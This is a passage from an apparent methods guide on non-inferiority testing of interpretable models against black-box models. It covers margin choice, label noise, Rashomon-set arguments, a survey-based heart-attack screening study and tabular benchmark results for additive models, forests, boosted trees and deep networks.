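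The two regulators disagree about whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows one if the new drug has an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. Under the EMA draft, advantages can't justify a wider margin at the planning stage, when they are only assumed, but they can be weighed once the trial has demonstrated them. Similarly, a hospital might accept an extra point of error for a model that its doctors can check, but the benefit of checking is only an assumption unless someone has measured it. The EMA approach seems better suited here because it keeps a doubtful benefit from lowering the standard for accuracy. The hospital can still decide later that interpretability is worth a measured loss of accuracy.

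Analysts sometimes choose the margin based on what their data can show. Brom and Weigang, who compare models that choose among options described in text, use a margin of 2 points because it is about the smallest that a comparison on their 2,000 items can support. They state this reason and advise users for whom errors are more serious to choose a smaller margin. For drug trials, the EMA draft calls it bad practice to adopt "an arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a relevant difference. It recommends admitting that the trial cannot support the claim.

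Choosing the margin after seeing the results is worse, because an analyst who sets it just above the upper confidence limit will always succeed. A model with 10 points more error would pass with a margin of 12 points. In a common version of this, researchers try to show that a new method is better, fail, and then describe the methods as "on par". The FDA does not accept a finding of non-inferiority from a trial that failed to show superiority unless the margin was set before the results were known. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives similar advice to engineers and computer scientists, and adds that a margin tied to a real requirement, such as a service agreement, is easier to defend than a round number.

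A researcher who cannot justify a particular margin can report the smallest one the data support, which is 2.5 points in the hospital's non-inferiority test. Readers can then apply their own margins, but the figure does not show that a loss of 2.5 points is acceptable. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports the smallest supported margin in addition to its 3-point test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives it instead of a pass or fail.

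### Mistakes that make two models look alike

Careless work usually makes a difference harder to find. This tends to make a superiority test fail, but it can make a non-inferiority test succeed falsely. Regulators therefore require *assay sensitivity*, the ability of a trial to detect a difference if one exists.

Wrong labels can make the difference between two models look smaller than it is. If a hospital records the outcome incorrectly for a random 10% of held-out patients, a true gap of 1.5 points in the error rate shrinks to 1.2 points on average, because a correct prediction for a mislabeled patient counts as wrong and an incorrect one counts as right. A poorly trained network or a held-out set with unusually many easy patients has a similar effect. More data make the interval narrower but don't correct any of these problems.

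Under the EMA draft, companies should check that the existing drug performed about as well in the new trial as in earlier ones. A hospital could likewise compare its network's performance with published results for the same kind of network on similar patients. If the network does much worse than expected, matching it is not a demanding test for an interpretable model.

### One good model is enough

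If one points score is non-inferior to the network, the best points score must be too, even if the analyst found the first one by luck. But if one score fails, another might still match the network. Before claiming that *no* points score does, the analyst has to search the class or have good reason to believe that the fitted score is close to the best.

A similar difficulty arises on the other side if the analyst wants to make a claim about black boxes in general. Matching one network does not show that a better network doesn't exist. What the analyst has to know depends on the conclusion:

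| Conclusion | Models whose performance the analyst must know |
|---|---|
| This interpretable model matches this black box | the two fitted models |
| The interpretable class contains a match for this black box | the two fitted models |
| No interpretable model matches this black box | the best interpretable model and this black box |
| This interpretable model matches every black box in a class | this interpretable model and the best black box |

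For deep networks, nobody can identify the best black box with certainty, so the practical substitute is to compare the interpretable model with several strong and different black boxes. If the analyst claims non-inferiority only when the interpretable model passes the test against every comparator, each test can use the full 5% level. This works because, if the claim is false, the model is worse than at least one comparator by the margin or more, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test against that comparator.

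Trying many *interpretable* models and reporting any that passes does require a correction. Suppose 20 points scores are all worse than the network by exactly the margin. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. The tests share the same patients, so the true probability would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. The hospital can either use the tuning data to choose one score to test, or test each of the 20 at a level of 0.25%.

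### A test on 442,067 survey respondents

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) reports a non-inferiority comparison of an interpretable model with nine alternatives, using data from the 2022 round of a large American telephone health survey. Of 442,067 respondents, 25,108 (5.7%) said a health professional had told them they had had a heart attack. The task was to identify these people from their other answers.

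The interpretable model was an *explainable boosting machine*, an additive model that learns its curves with boosted trees and adds terms for some pairs of variables. The alternatives included logistic regression, a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees, a neural network and two *tabular foundation models*, TabPFN v2 and TabICL. Tabular foundation models are networks that their developers have already trained on many other tables. A user supplies the training cases as part of the input, and the network makes predictions without further training.

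The team measured performance with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random person who reports a heart attack gets a higher score than a random person who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends on pairs of people, so the formula for a mean difference in loss does not apply. The team instead used DeLong's method, which gives a standard error for the difference between two AUROCs measured on the same people.

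The team split the data five times into training (60%), tuning (20%) and test sets (20%, or about 88,400 people). They averaged the AUROCs over the five splits and ran the formal tests on the first split, with a margin of 0.005. The table shows results for six of the ten models. Its last two columns use only the 34 variables the survey collected in both 2022 and 2023.

| Model | 39 variables, 2022 | 37 variables, 2022 | 34 variables, 2022 | 34 variables, 2023 |
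|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8389 | 0.8378 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8411 | 0.8395 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8423 | 0.8410 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8410 | 0.8401 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8385 | 0.8373 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8420 | 0.8411 |

The second column excludes two variables: an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest CT scan. Both can be consequences of the heart attack or of its diagnosis, so a model that uses them is partly predicting the heart attack from its own consequences, a problem called *target leakage*. Removing them lowered the AUROC of all ten models by 0.049 to 0.051, about 50 times the gap between the explainable boosting machine and TabICL.

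A strong leaking variable can also make models look alike, because every model can use it. That does not seem to explain the result here, since the gap between the explainable boosting machine and TabICL was 0.0006 with the leaking variables and 0.0010 without them. When the team kept only 15 variables that people can report without medical contact, the explainable boosting machine had the highest AUROC of all ten models, though by a trivial amount.

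The explainable boosting machine was non-inferior to all nine alternatives on every set of variables, even after a correction for multiple testing. With 37 variables, it was also equivalent to all of them except TabPFN v2, which scored 0.0042 lower (90% interval 0.0031 to 0.0053). That interval extends past the 0.005 margin, so the data do not establish equivalence, but the explainable boosting machine is still non-inferior because it scored higher. TabPFN v2 could use only 10,000 training cases at a time, which may explain its lower score.

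Bin Tareaf and colleagues set the margin at 0.005 before running the full analysis. They gave three reasons: they considered 0.005 smaller than any meaningful difference, it was about a tenth of the effect of the leaking variables, and it was of the same order as the variation between random splits. None of these reasons concerns the harm done by a wrong prediction, and the last two depend on quantities they measured in the same study. They recorded their plan in version-controlled files but did not register it externally, so outsiders have to rely on the team's own record.

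The margin is also generous for this task. With 37 variables, the best and worst of the ten models differ by only 0.0045, which is less than the margin. The precision of the comparison is more persuasive than the model's pass. If the interval for TabICL's lead of 0.0010 was about as wide as the one for TabPFN v2, its upper end was near 0.002, and the data would have supported a margin less than half as large.

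A screening program could judge a difference of 0.0016 in AUROC more easily if it were expressed as numbers of people. The team set each model's decision threshold to detect at least 85% of cases in the 2022 tuning data, then applied the models and thresholds unchanged to 430,755 respondents from 2023. The explainable boosting machine detected 85.9% of cases and correctly cleared 65.6% of the other respondents, compared with 85.7% and 66.2% for TabICL. In this sample, the explainable boosting machine found roughly 50 more cases than TabICL and raised roughly 2,400 more false alarms.

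The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. Before recalibration, the probabilities from the explainable boosting machine and the other conventionally trained models were far off, because the team had given extra weight to the rare positive cases in training. The foundation models had no such weighting, and their probabilities were much closer. A simple recalibration on the tuning data reduced every model's average calibration error to 0.005 or less.

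The overall AUROC also did not show a difference between men and women. At the common threshold, the explainable boosting machine detected 89.0% of the men who reported a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women. One of the boosted-tree models had nearly the same gap. The team edited the terms involving sex in the explainable boosting machine and adjusted its intercepts, which reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 1. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and they can also be used with a black box. The advantage of the explainable boosting machine was that the team could see how sex affected its predictions through age, general health and smoking.

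Every model's AUROC was 0.0009 to 0.0016 lower in 2023 than in 2022, and the ranking hardly changed. This is evidence that the near-parity was not specific to one year's sample. But this is an easy test, because both samples come from the same survey in the same country, one year apart. The study does not show how the models would compare on hospital records.

The survey can capture only heart attacks that respondents survived, had diagnosed and remember. The models therefore identify past heart attacks rather than predict future ones. Some respondents will have answered incorrectly, and random errors in their answers reduce the differences between models. Some leakage may also remain. For example, the time since a person's last checkup can depend on an earlier heart attack.

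## Results on sixteen datasets and what they depend on

Cecil and Mentch ran their ten-fold cross-validated test on 16 public datasets. The interpretable class was always linear, with ordinary linear regression for numerical outcomes and logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. They compared it with a random forest from the Python library scikit-learn, using 100 trees for regression and 1,000 for classification. The loss was squared error for regression and *log loss* for classification. Log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. They did not test a deep network.

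The test rejected the linear class on ten datasets and kept it on six. The table shows all six of these and six of the rejections:

| Dataset | Outcome | Cases | Features | Statistic | Does the test reject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | income above $50,000 | 30,162 | 96 | −4.72 | no |
| COMPAS | re-arrest | 6,172 | 9 | −7.87 | no |
| Telco | customer leaves | 7,043 | 8 | −12.16 | no |
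| Bike Sharing | daily rentals | 731 | 12 | −0.17 | no |
| Facebook Metrics | response to a post | 499 | 15 | −3.65 | no |
| Parkinsons | symptom score | 5,875 | 21 | −20.96 | no |
| German Credit | bad credit risk | 1,000 | 49 | 1.35 | yes |
| Abalone | age of a shellfish | 4,177 | 10 | 1.64 | yes |
| Servo | response time of a motor | 167 | 11 | 3.43 | yes |
| Monks | an artificial rule | 124 | 12 | 4.71 | yes |
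| Melting Point | melting point of a drug | 274 | 1,143 | 5.86 | yes |
| Concrete | strength of concrete | 1,030 | 9 | 14.92 | yes |

The other four rejections were on data about films (3.84), cars (5.22), Boston house prices (6.06) and computer processors (14.00).

### Reading the statistics

A positive statistic means that the forest predicted better. One sentence in the paper reverses this, describing the statistic as large when the forest's errors are much larger. This is evidently a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's definition and the decisions in its table.

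German Credit and Abalone count as rejections only because the test used a 10% level. Their statistics exceed the 10% threshold of 1.28 but not the 5% threshold of 1.645, so at 5% there would be eight rejections among the sixteen datasets instead of ten. Sixteen tests at the 10% level can produce up to 1.6 false rejections on average, and these two are the most likely candidates because the other eight rejections all have statistics above 3.4.

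On five of the six datasets where the test did not reject the null hypothesis, the forest did clearly worse than the linear model. Only Bike Sharing has a statistic near zero. Parkinsons has the most extreme statistic, but many of its records come from the same patients. The six include the four largest datasets, so a shortage of data does not explain the non-rejections.

A large forest can approximate a linear function closely, so the best forest cannot be much worse than the best linear model. A strongly negative statistic therefore shows that the algorithm produced a poor forest from the available data. We can infer little from it about whether a better-trained black box would outperform the linear model.

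The statistic grows with the number of cases, so it also does not measure the size of a difference. Dividing it by the square root of that number gives the average difference as a fraction of the standard deviation of the differences across cases. This is about 0.27 for Servo but only 0.025 for Abalone, which has 25 times as many cases. For Adult Income it is 0.027 in the linear model's favor, which is also small despite a statistic of −4.72.

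Some of the rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because the selective route requires a fitted model close to the best in its class. The Melting Point data have 1,143 features but only 274 cases, so least squares can fit the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways, and the solution it returns may be far from the best linear model. A regression that used only a few of the features might do much better. For the processor data, with 36 features and 209 cases, the expected error of least squares is about 24% above that of the best linear model, according to a textbook formula for normally distributed features. For Concrete the figure is about 1%, so the Concrete result is much better evidence against the whole linear class.

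Correctly rejecting linear models does not rule out other interpretable classes. The Monks data are artificial, and their sample size identifies them as the first of three well-known puzzles about imaginary robots. In this puzzle, a robot belongs to the target group if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. No linear model can represent "the same shape", but the rule is easy to read, and a small decision tree can express it exactly.

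### How the comparator and the loss affect the result

A weak comparator makes the test less likely to reject, and there are two reasons to think that some of these forests were weak.

One is the number of features that each tree may consider when it splits the data. By default, scikit-learn's regression forests consider all of them, a method known as *bagging*, while many other programs consider a random third. In *Randomization as Regularization*, Mentch and Zhou (2019) found in simulations that forests restricted to a third of the features predicted better than bagging when the outcomes were noisy, but worse when the signal was strong. The best proportion rose steadily with the strength of the signal. They found the same pattern when they added noise to real data, using ten of the 11 regression datasets that later appeared in the model-class experiment. An analyst can choose the proportion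 by inner cross-validation on the training folds without affecting the guarantee on false rejections.

The other concerns log loss, which is infinite if all 1,000 trees give an outcome a probability of zero and it happens. Software usually avoids this by replacing zero with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁵, which gives a loss of 34.5. In an invented example with 1,000 people, suppose that the forest's loss is 0.02 lower than the logistic model's for 999 of them. For the last person, the forest gave the actual outcome a probability of zero and the logistic model gave it 5%, a loss of 3.0. The forest's total loss is about 20 lower for the 999 people but 31.5 higher for the last, so its average loss is higher.

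A small number of such cases would be enough to produce the negative statistics in the table. If k of them account for nearly all of the difference between the models, the statistic is about −√k, regardless of the size of the penalty. Matching the table would take about 22 such people out of 30,162 in Adult Income, about 62 out of 6,172 in COMPAS, and about 148 out of 7,043 in Telco. This calculation does not show that the forests made these errors.

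To fix this, the analyst could recalibrate the forest's probabilities on part of the training data, or require more cases at each endpoint of a tree so that fewer probabilities reach 0 or 1. Another option is to use the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which never exceeds 1 per case. Any of these changes might reverse the results for Adult Income, COMPAS and Telco.

The choice of loss can also matter for German Credit. According to slides by Boner, Chen and colleagues for *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (2024), a decision tree with four endpoints is as accurate as black boxes on those data, and five endpoints are enough for COMPAS. Accuracy depends only on whether a predicted probability is above or below 50%, whereas log loss depends on its exact value. The four-endpoint tree's result is therefore consistent with the rejection of logistic regression,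 which involved a different model class and a different loss.

### Boosted trees on some of the same data

Published comparisons with boosted trees suggest that a stronger comparator would have changed at least one result. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced a software package containing the explainable boosting machine, reported these AUROCs:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Explainable boosting machine |
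|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| Telecom churn | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.851 |

On Adult Income, the random forest again did slightly worse than logistic regression, but boosted trees did better than both. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reprints this comparison with a higher figure for XGBoost, 0.927, and gives uncertainties of 0.003 or less for each model. A test of logistic regression against boosted trees would therefore probably reject logistic regression on these data, though a model with a high AUROC can still have a poor log loss.

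The telecom data appear to have the same source as Telco, although Cecil and Mentch used only eight features. On their data, the forest ranked customers better than logistic regression did. This fits the suspicion that the forest's very high log loss on Telco came from extreme probabilities rather than poor ranking, but the difference in features could also explain why the forest ranked customers better here.

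The explainable boosting machine matched XGBoost on both datasets. Rejecting logistic regression on Adult Income would therefore show that straight lines are too restrictive, but a hospital or lender could still find an additive model with curves that performs as well as the boosted trees. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found a similar pattern across ten datasets from health care, criminal justice, finance and retail, each with 500 to 250,000 cases. Explainable boosting machines and shallow boosted trees had the best average results, and four kinds of additive model were within 0.2 percentage points of each other in average AUROC. These results are a reason to try additive models on a new task, but the models still need to be tested there because an average over ten datasets can hide a large gap on one of them.

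### The share of models that are good

Simple classes do sometimes predict as well as complex ones, and researchers have tried to explain when this happens. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), the published version of their 2019 paper, base their explanation on the *Rashomon ratio*, which is the share of all models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. Their argument has four steps:

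1. Take a complex class that contains a simpler one. For example, the complex class could be all linear models and the simple one all points scores.
2. Suppose that a share r of the complex class has a risk within γ of the best.
3. If the N simple models were spread through the complex class like random draws, the probability that none of them is near-best would be about (1 − r)ᴺ. With 100,000 simple models and a ratio of only 0.0053%, this is about 0.5%.
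4. If at least one simple model is near-best, the analyst can search the simple class alone. With high probability, the lowest training loss found there exceeds the risk of the best complex model by no more than γ plus an allowance for sampling error. For right-or-wrong losses and 10,000 cases, the allowance is about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Points scores are not a random sample of linear models, and Semenova and colleagues call the assumption in step 3 artificial. They replace it with the assumptions that every near-best complex model has a simple model close to it and that the loss changes smoothly from one model to the next. A larger Rashomon set can then contain more near-best models that differ substantially from one another, each with a simple model close to it that also predicts well.

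The first of these assumptions matters most. If the best complex model has a close simple neighbor, at least one good simple model exists, however small the Rashomon set is. The size of the set affects only how many good simple models there are. The theorem is therefore most useful to someone who already has reason to believe that the simple class can approximate the complex one.

Semenova and colleagues also looked for the connection in 38 classification datasets. They could not count every model, so they estimated the ratio from random samples of decision trees seven levels deep, with a tolerance of five percentage points. They compared five algorithms, including logistic regression, CART and random forests. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the algorithms' training accuracies were within about five points of each other, and test accuracies were close to training accuracies.

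This is weaker support than it may seem. Five points is more than most margins a hospital would accept. The ratios described as large were around 10⁻³⁷ percent, so by the calculation in step 3, the simple class would need more than 10³⁹ models to be likely to contain a good one by chance. Random spread cannot explain why the simple algorithms did well on these data, so the good simple models must exist for some other reason, such as features that already carry most of the signal in a simple form.

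The experiment also produced exceptions to the rule of thumb that similar results from several algorithms indicate a large Rashomon set. The algorithms performed similarly on data about forged banknotes and on images of handwritten fours and nines, even though the estimated Rashomon ratio was small. An analyst who gets similar results from five algorithms therefore has a reason to search for a simple model but may not find one.

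### How noise favors simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, proposed an explanation for why so many datasets about people allow simple models. Whether someone commits another crime within two years depends partly on chance events that no dataset records, such as finding a job. They model this noise by flipping each yes-or-no label with a probability ρ below one half, and trace its effects:

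1. Noise makes the loss more variable. A model with an error rate of 10% has an error rate of 26% after 20% of the labels flip, and the variance of its loss on one case rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
2. More variable losses make the training data a less reliable guide, so the gap between training and held-out performance widens.
3. An analyst who notices the gap in cross-validation switches to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower CART trees.
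4. Near-best models make up a larger share of a simpler class. On 14 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as trees grew from one level to seven, because the number of bad trees increased much faster than the number of good ones.

The first argument then applies again, so an even simpler model may be among the many good ones. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets more than proofs do.

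Steps 2 and 3 are about how much an algorithm can learn from a limited sample. With ten times the data, the same analyst might find that a deeper tree does better in cross-validation. The argument therefore explains why a *fitted* simple model often matches a fitted complex one on noisy data. It does not show that the best models in the two classes have equal risk, as the null hypothesis of the class-level test requires.

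Boner and colleagues worked out how much simplification a given amount of noise produces when the analyst penalizes complexity. Suppose an algorithm minimizes the error rate plus a penalty λ for each endpoint of a tree. If a tree's error rate is e before the labels flip, it is (1 − 2ρ)e + ρ afterwards. The algorithm then minimizes

(1 − 2ρ)e + ρ + λ × (number of endpoints).

Dropping the constant ρ and dividing by 1 − 2ρ does not change which tree is best, so this is equivalent to using the original labels with a penalty of λ/(1 − 2ρ). For COMPAS, cross-validation chose a penalty of 0.0077, so an extra endpoint has to lower the error rate by at least 0.77 percentage points. If 30% of the labels flip, it has to lower the error rate on the original labels by at least 1.9 points. In experiments on re-arrest and credit data, the best trees shrank roughly as the formula predicts.

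The result holds for right-or-wrong losses averaged over many random label flips, and for noise that affects every case equally. Boner and colleagues have not extended it to the log loss of logistic regression. The result also depends on the penalty, because without one, flipping labels at the same rate for every case never changes which of two models has the lower risk.

### Noise that closes a gap and noise that hides it

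Flipping a fraction ρ of the labels multiplies the difference between two models' error rates by 1 − 2ρ, so flipping a quarter of them reduces a gap of ten points to five. Enough noise can bring the gap below a hospital's margin, which makes the simpler model good enough to use. The gap reaches zero only when ρ is one half and the labels are random.

Other kinds of randomness can make two model classes perform exactly the same. Suppose patients have a 10% risk of dying, or 30% if they take two particular drugs together. Detecting this interaction requires a more complex model. But if the loss counts only misclassifications, the best prediction for every patient is survival, and a rule that ignores the drugs is as good as any black box. The interaction still matters under squared error or log loss, because those losses are lower for a model that distinguishes a 10% risk from a 30% risk.

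Cecil and Mentch added noise to four of their datasets. They flipped up to 25% of the Monks labels, and for the Boston, Concrete and Servo data, they added noise to the outcomes until its variance equaled that of the original outcome. Rejections became rarer, partly because the gap itself narrowed and partly because precision fell.

For Monks, label noise shrank the gap itself. The rule behind the data is known, so the log loss of the best models can be calculated directly, assuming every combination of attributes is equally likely. Without noise, the best logistic model has a log loss 0.48 higher than that of the true rule. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the difference is only 0.09. Logistic regression is still the worse class, but the smaller gap is much harder to detect with 124 test cases.

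For the three regression datasets, the gap between the best models stayed the same, but the test can lose much of its precision. For example, suppose that the outcome has a variance of 1 and that a linear model and a forest have mean squared errors of 0.4 and 0.1. Adding noise with a variance of 1 raises these to 1.4 and 1.1. The difference is still 0.3, but its standard error more than doubles if the errors are roughly normal. A statistic of 3.43, like the one for Servo, would then fall to about 1.5, close to the 10% threshold of 1.28.

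The forests may also have performed worse than necessary because they considered all the features at every split, a setting that did badly on noisy data in Mentch and Zhou's simulations. A better-tuned forest might restore some of the lost rejections, even at the same noise level.

Rejection rates alone cannot separate these effects, but the average difference in loss and its standard error can help. In an experiment with added noise, the analyst can also train models on the noisy outcomes and measure their loss on the original ones, which shows how much the fitted models have changed. A hospital cannot remove the natural noise from its records this way, so it has to collect more cases.

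## Comparisons with deep networks on tables, images and text

A deep network can replace the random forest as the comparator without changing the statistical methods. But the analyst has more to settle beforehand, because a network's performance depends on its random seed, how well it was tuned, and sometimes the data its developers used before the hospital received the model.

### Setting up the comparison

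A hospital that has already chosen a trained network can freeze it and compare it with the interpretable model on one split. If it has not chosen one yet, it could train ten networks with different seeds and average their losses, which describes a typical run. It could also average the ten networks' *predictions* and measure the loss of the result, which gives a stronger comparator. For squared error,

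average loss of the single networks = loss of the averaged prediction + variance of the predictions.

If two networks give a patient who dies a risk of 20% and 40%, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.36, which average 0.50. Averaging their predictions gives 30%, which has a squared error of 0.49. The hospital should use whichever version it would deploy, a single network or the average, in the comparison.

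Tuning can matter more than the seed. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on a benchmark of 51 public datasets. It tested most of them with default settings, with the best of 201 settings, and with a weighted combination of several settings. It rated the results on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of doing better on a dataset. With default settings, a neural network called RealMLP led the explainable boosting machine by 44 points, which is a 56% chance of doing better on a dataset. When both used weighted combinations, the lead was 277 points, or an 83% chance. An analyst who left both models untuned could easily have concluded that they performed equally well.

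Models given the same number of trial settings can take different amounts of computing time to tune. RealMLP took about five times as long as the explainable boosting machine. Each run had a one-hour limit, but it failed to stop the explainable boosting machine, which gave that model a slight advantage.

*Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black-Box Counterparts?* (2024) used 110 datasets to test a form of regression that favors simple terms. On the numerical outcomes, the regression explained 68% of the variance in held-out data on average, compared with 54% for neural networks and 72% for random forests. The neural networks were too small for this result to be evidence about deep learning. They had between one and five hidden units, the elements that do the computing between input and output, while modern networks often have thousands.

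Both models also need the same inputs if the question is about the form of the model. The inputs differed in the Singapore comparison, where the network used 60 variables and the readable score used 16. If a network also uses scans or doctors' notes, the hospital can fit a second network to the table alone and see how much of the advantage remains. Erickson and colleagues added no features built by experts, and they acknowledge that doing so could change the ranking. Interpretable models may gain more from these features, because a network can form its own combinations of variables.

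Finally, the test cases must not have appeared in any earlier training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL were first trained on artificial tables and TabDPT on real ones. Public datasets circulate in many copies, so the training data for a model built on real tables may already include the test cases and their outcomes.

A high score alone does not show that a model saw the test answers during training. On a dataset about pregnancy risks, TabDPT had a log loss of 0.405, compared with 0.557 for the explainable boosting machine. TabICL reached 0.410 without training on real tables, so TabDPT could have achieved its lead without leaked answers.

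Training a model on artificial tables keeps a public benchmark's test cases out of the training data, but developers may still select on those cases by keeping the designs that score best. Because of the winner's curse, the winning scores then tend to overstate performance on new data. A hospital can avoid both problems by testing on its own unpublished records.

### Results on tables

Erickson and colleagues started from 1,053 datasets used in earlier studies and kept those that represent a real prediction task, can reasonably be split at random, and have between 500 and 250,000 training cases. Their benchmark includes two interpretable classes, linear models and explainable boosting machines. It doesn't include points scores or small trees, so it can't show how those compare with deep networks.

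The benchmark accepts new models. Cheng and colleagues reproduce the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, and the table shows a few of its 99 entries. All the ratings except Kumo-Tabular's are for weighted combinations of settings. The last column follows from the definition of Elo.

| Method | Type | Elo | Chance of beating the explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 98% |
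| RealMLP | deep network | 1,476 | 78% |
| TabM | deep network | 1,422 | 72% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,411 | 71% |
| Explainable boosting machine | additive | 1,254 | – |
| Random forest | many trees | 1,173 | 39% |
| Linear model | linear | 988 | 18% |

By Elo rating, the additive model clearly trails the best black boxes, although it beats the random forest more often than not. But the rating depends only on which model wins, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1.

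Erickson and colleagues' results for each dataset give a different impression. TabM is a convenient network to compare against because it ran on all 51 datasets, and choosing one network in advance avoids picking whichever happened to do best. On the 30 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, TabM had the higher AUROC on 22, the explainable boosting machine had the higher AUROC on six, and they tied on two. The median gap was only 0.003. The explainable boosting machine was at most 0.010 behind on 29 of the 30 datasets, and on 19 it was at most 0.005 behind, which was the margin in the heart-attack screening study.

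On the 13 datasets with a numerical outcome, the gaps were much larger. The measure there is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. TabM's was lower on ten datasets, and on eight of them the additive model's error was at least 10% higher. These are some of the results on both kinds of task:

| Task | Measure | Linear model | Explainable boosting machine | TabM | TabPFN v2 |
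|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | AUROC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.839 |
| German Credit | AUROC | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.792 |
| Software defects | AUROC | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.773 |
| Accepting a coupon while driving | AUROC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.837 |
| Medical insurance costs | error | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,511 | 4,568 |
| Strength of concrete | error | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.15 | 4.12 |
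| Noise from an airfoil | error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.14 | 1.07 |

Higher AUROC and lower error are better. The small differences are not reliable. The AUROC for diabetes, for example, varied between splits with a standard deviation of more than 0.02. Erickson and colleagues also ran significance tests on each dataset, but the 9 or 30 splits they compared share many cases, so the tests may overstate the significance of the differences.

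Concrete is a useful case because the linear class did much worse than a random forest on it in Cecil and Mentch's experiment. An additive model with curves and some pair terms removes most of the linear model's disadvantage, and its error is lower than a tuned random forest's 5.11. The deep networks still do about 5% better. Someone who tested only the linear model would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy an interpretable model loses on this task.

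Even a linear model can match the networks on small datasets. In predicting whether members of a fitness club attend a class (1,500 cases), logistic regression and TabM both had an AUROC of 0.818. On data about blood donors (748 cases), logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.755 and TabM had 0.741.

An interpretable model can outperform a deep network and still do worse than another black-box model. On a marketing dataset of 50,000 customers, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.833 and the deep network TabM scored 0.821, but CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, scored 0.845.

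The additive model falls furthest behind on physical problems such as airfoil noise and protein structure. The likely reason, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), is that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on interactions among many variables. Many of the yes-or-no datasets instead concern what customers or patients will do, much of which may be unpredictable from the inputs. The measures also differ, and some errors that would increase squared error don't affect AUROC.

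Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a larger benchmark on which linear models show a similar contrast. They rated almost as high as random forests on its 98 classification datasets (948 against 962) but far lower on its 44 regression datasets (793 against 924).

The additive model lost by a wide margin on only one yes-or-no dataset, the coupon data. This dataset comes from a paper on interpretable rule sets that Rudin co-wrote, and the benchmark does not include rule sets. The result is evidence against this additive model on this task, but a different interpretable class might do better.

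### A larger gap for a simpler additive model

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) found a wider gap. Selbæk and Hammer mainly studied explanations of black boxes, but they also fitted interpretable models directly. On the classification datasets among their 13 real datasets, the average AUROC was 0.917 for black boxes, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. The additive model's average was therefore halfway between those of the linear model and the black boxes.

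The figure of 0.917 is the average score of gradient boosting, random forests, support vector machines and a neural network, not the performance of a deep network. The best of the four on each dataset would have scored at least as high on average. The additive model had one smooth curve per variable and no pair terms, which may be why its gap is larger than is typical for the explainable boosting machine. Selbæk and Hammer also chose datasets with mostly continuous variables.

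They describe 0.900 as the best score any additive function can reach on these data and attribute the rest of the gap to interactions. But 0.900 is the score of one fitted model, and a better-fitted additive model might score higher. Interactions are a plausible explanation for the rest of the gap, though this comparison does not establish it.

Their main experiment bears on Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes. They turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it assigns to the variables. The best of these predictors reached 0.895, slightly below the additive model fitted directly. A user who plans to understand a model only through one curve per variable gains no accuracy by starting from a black box, unless the black box itself makes the predictions.

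### How readable the additive models are

The explainable boosting machine counts as interpretable because a reader can plot each of its terms. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) objects that the plots for pairs of variables are often so irregular that nobody can interpret them or check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them. A hospital that needs its doctors to check the curves may therefore have to accept slightly more error than the benchmark figures suggest.

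The highest-rated version of the explainable boosting machine is also a combination of many fitted models. For a numerical outcome, the average of additive models is still additive, so the hospital can plot the averaged curves. For a yes-or-no outcome, the curves usually add up on the scale of log-odds, and averaging probabilities produces a model that is no longer additive on that scale. The hospital would have to average the log-odds instead and test the resulting model, or use a single fitted model. In the 2025 results, the explainable boosting machine scored 56 Elo points lower with tuning alone than with tuning and the final combination.

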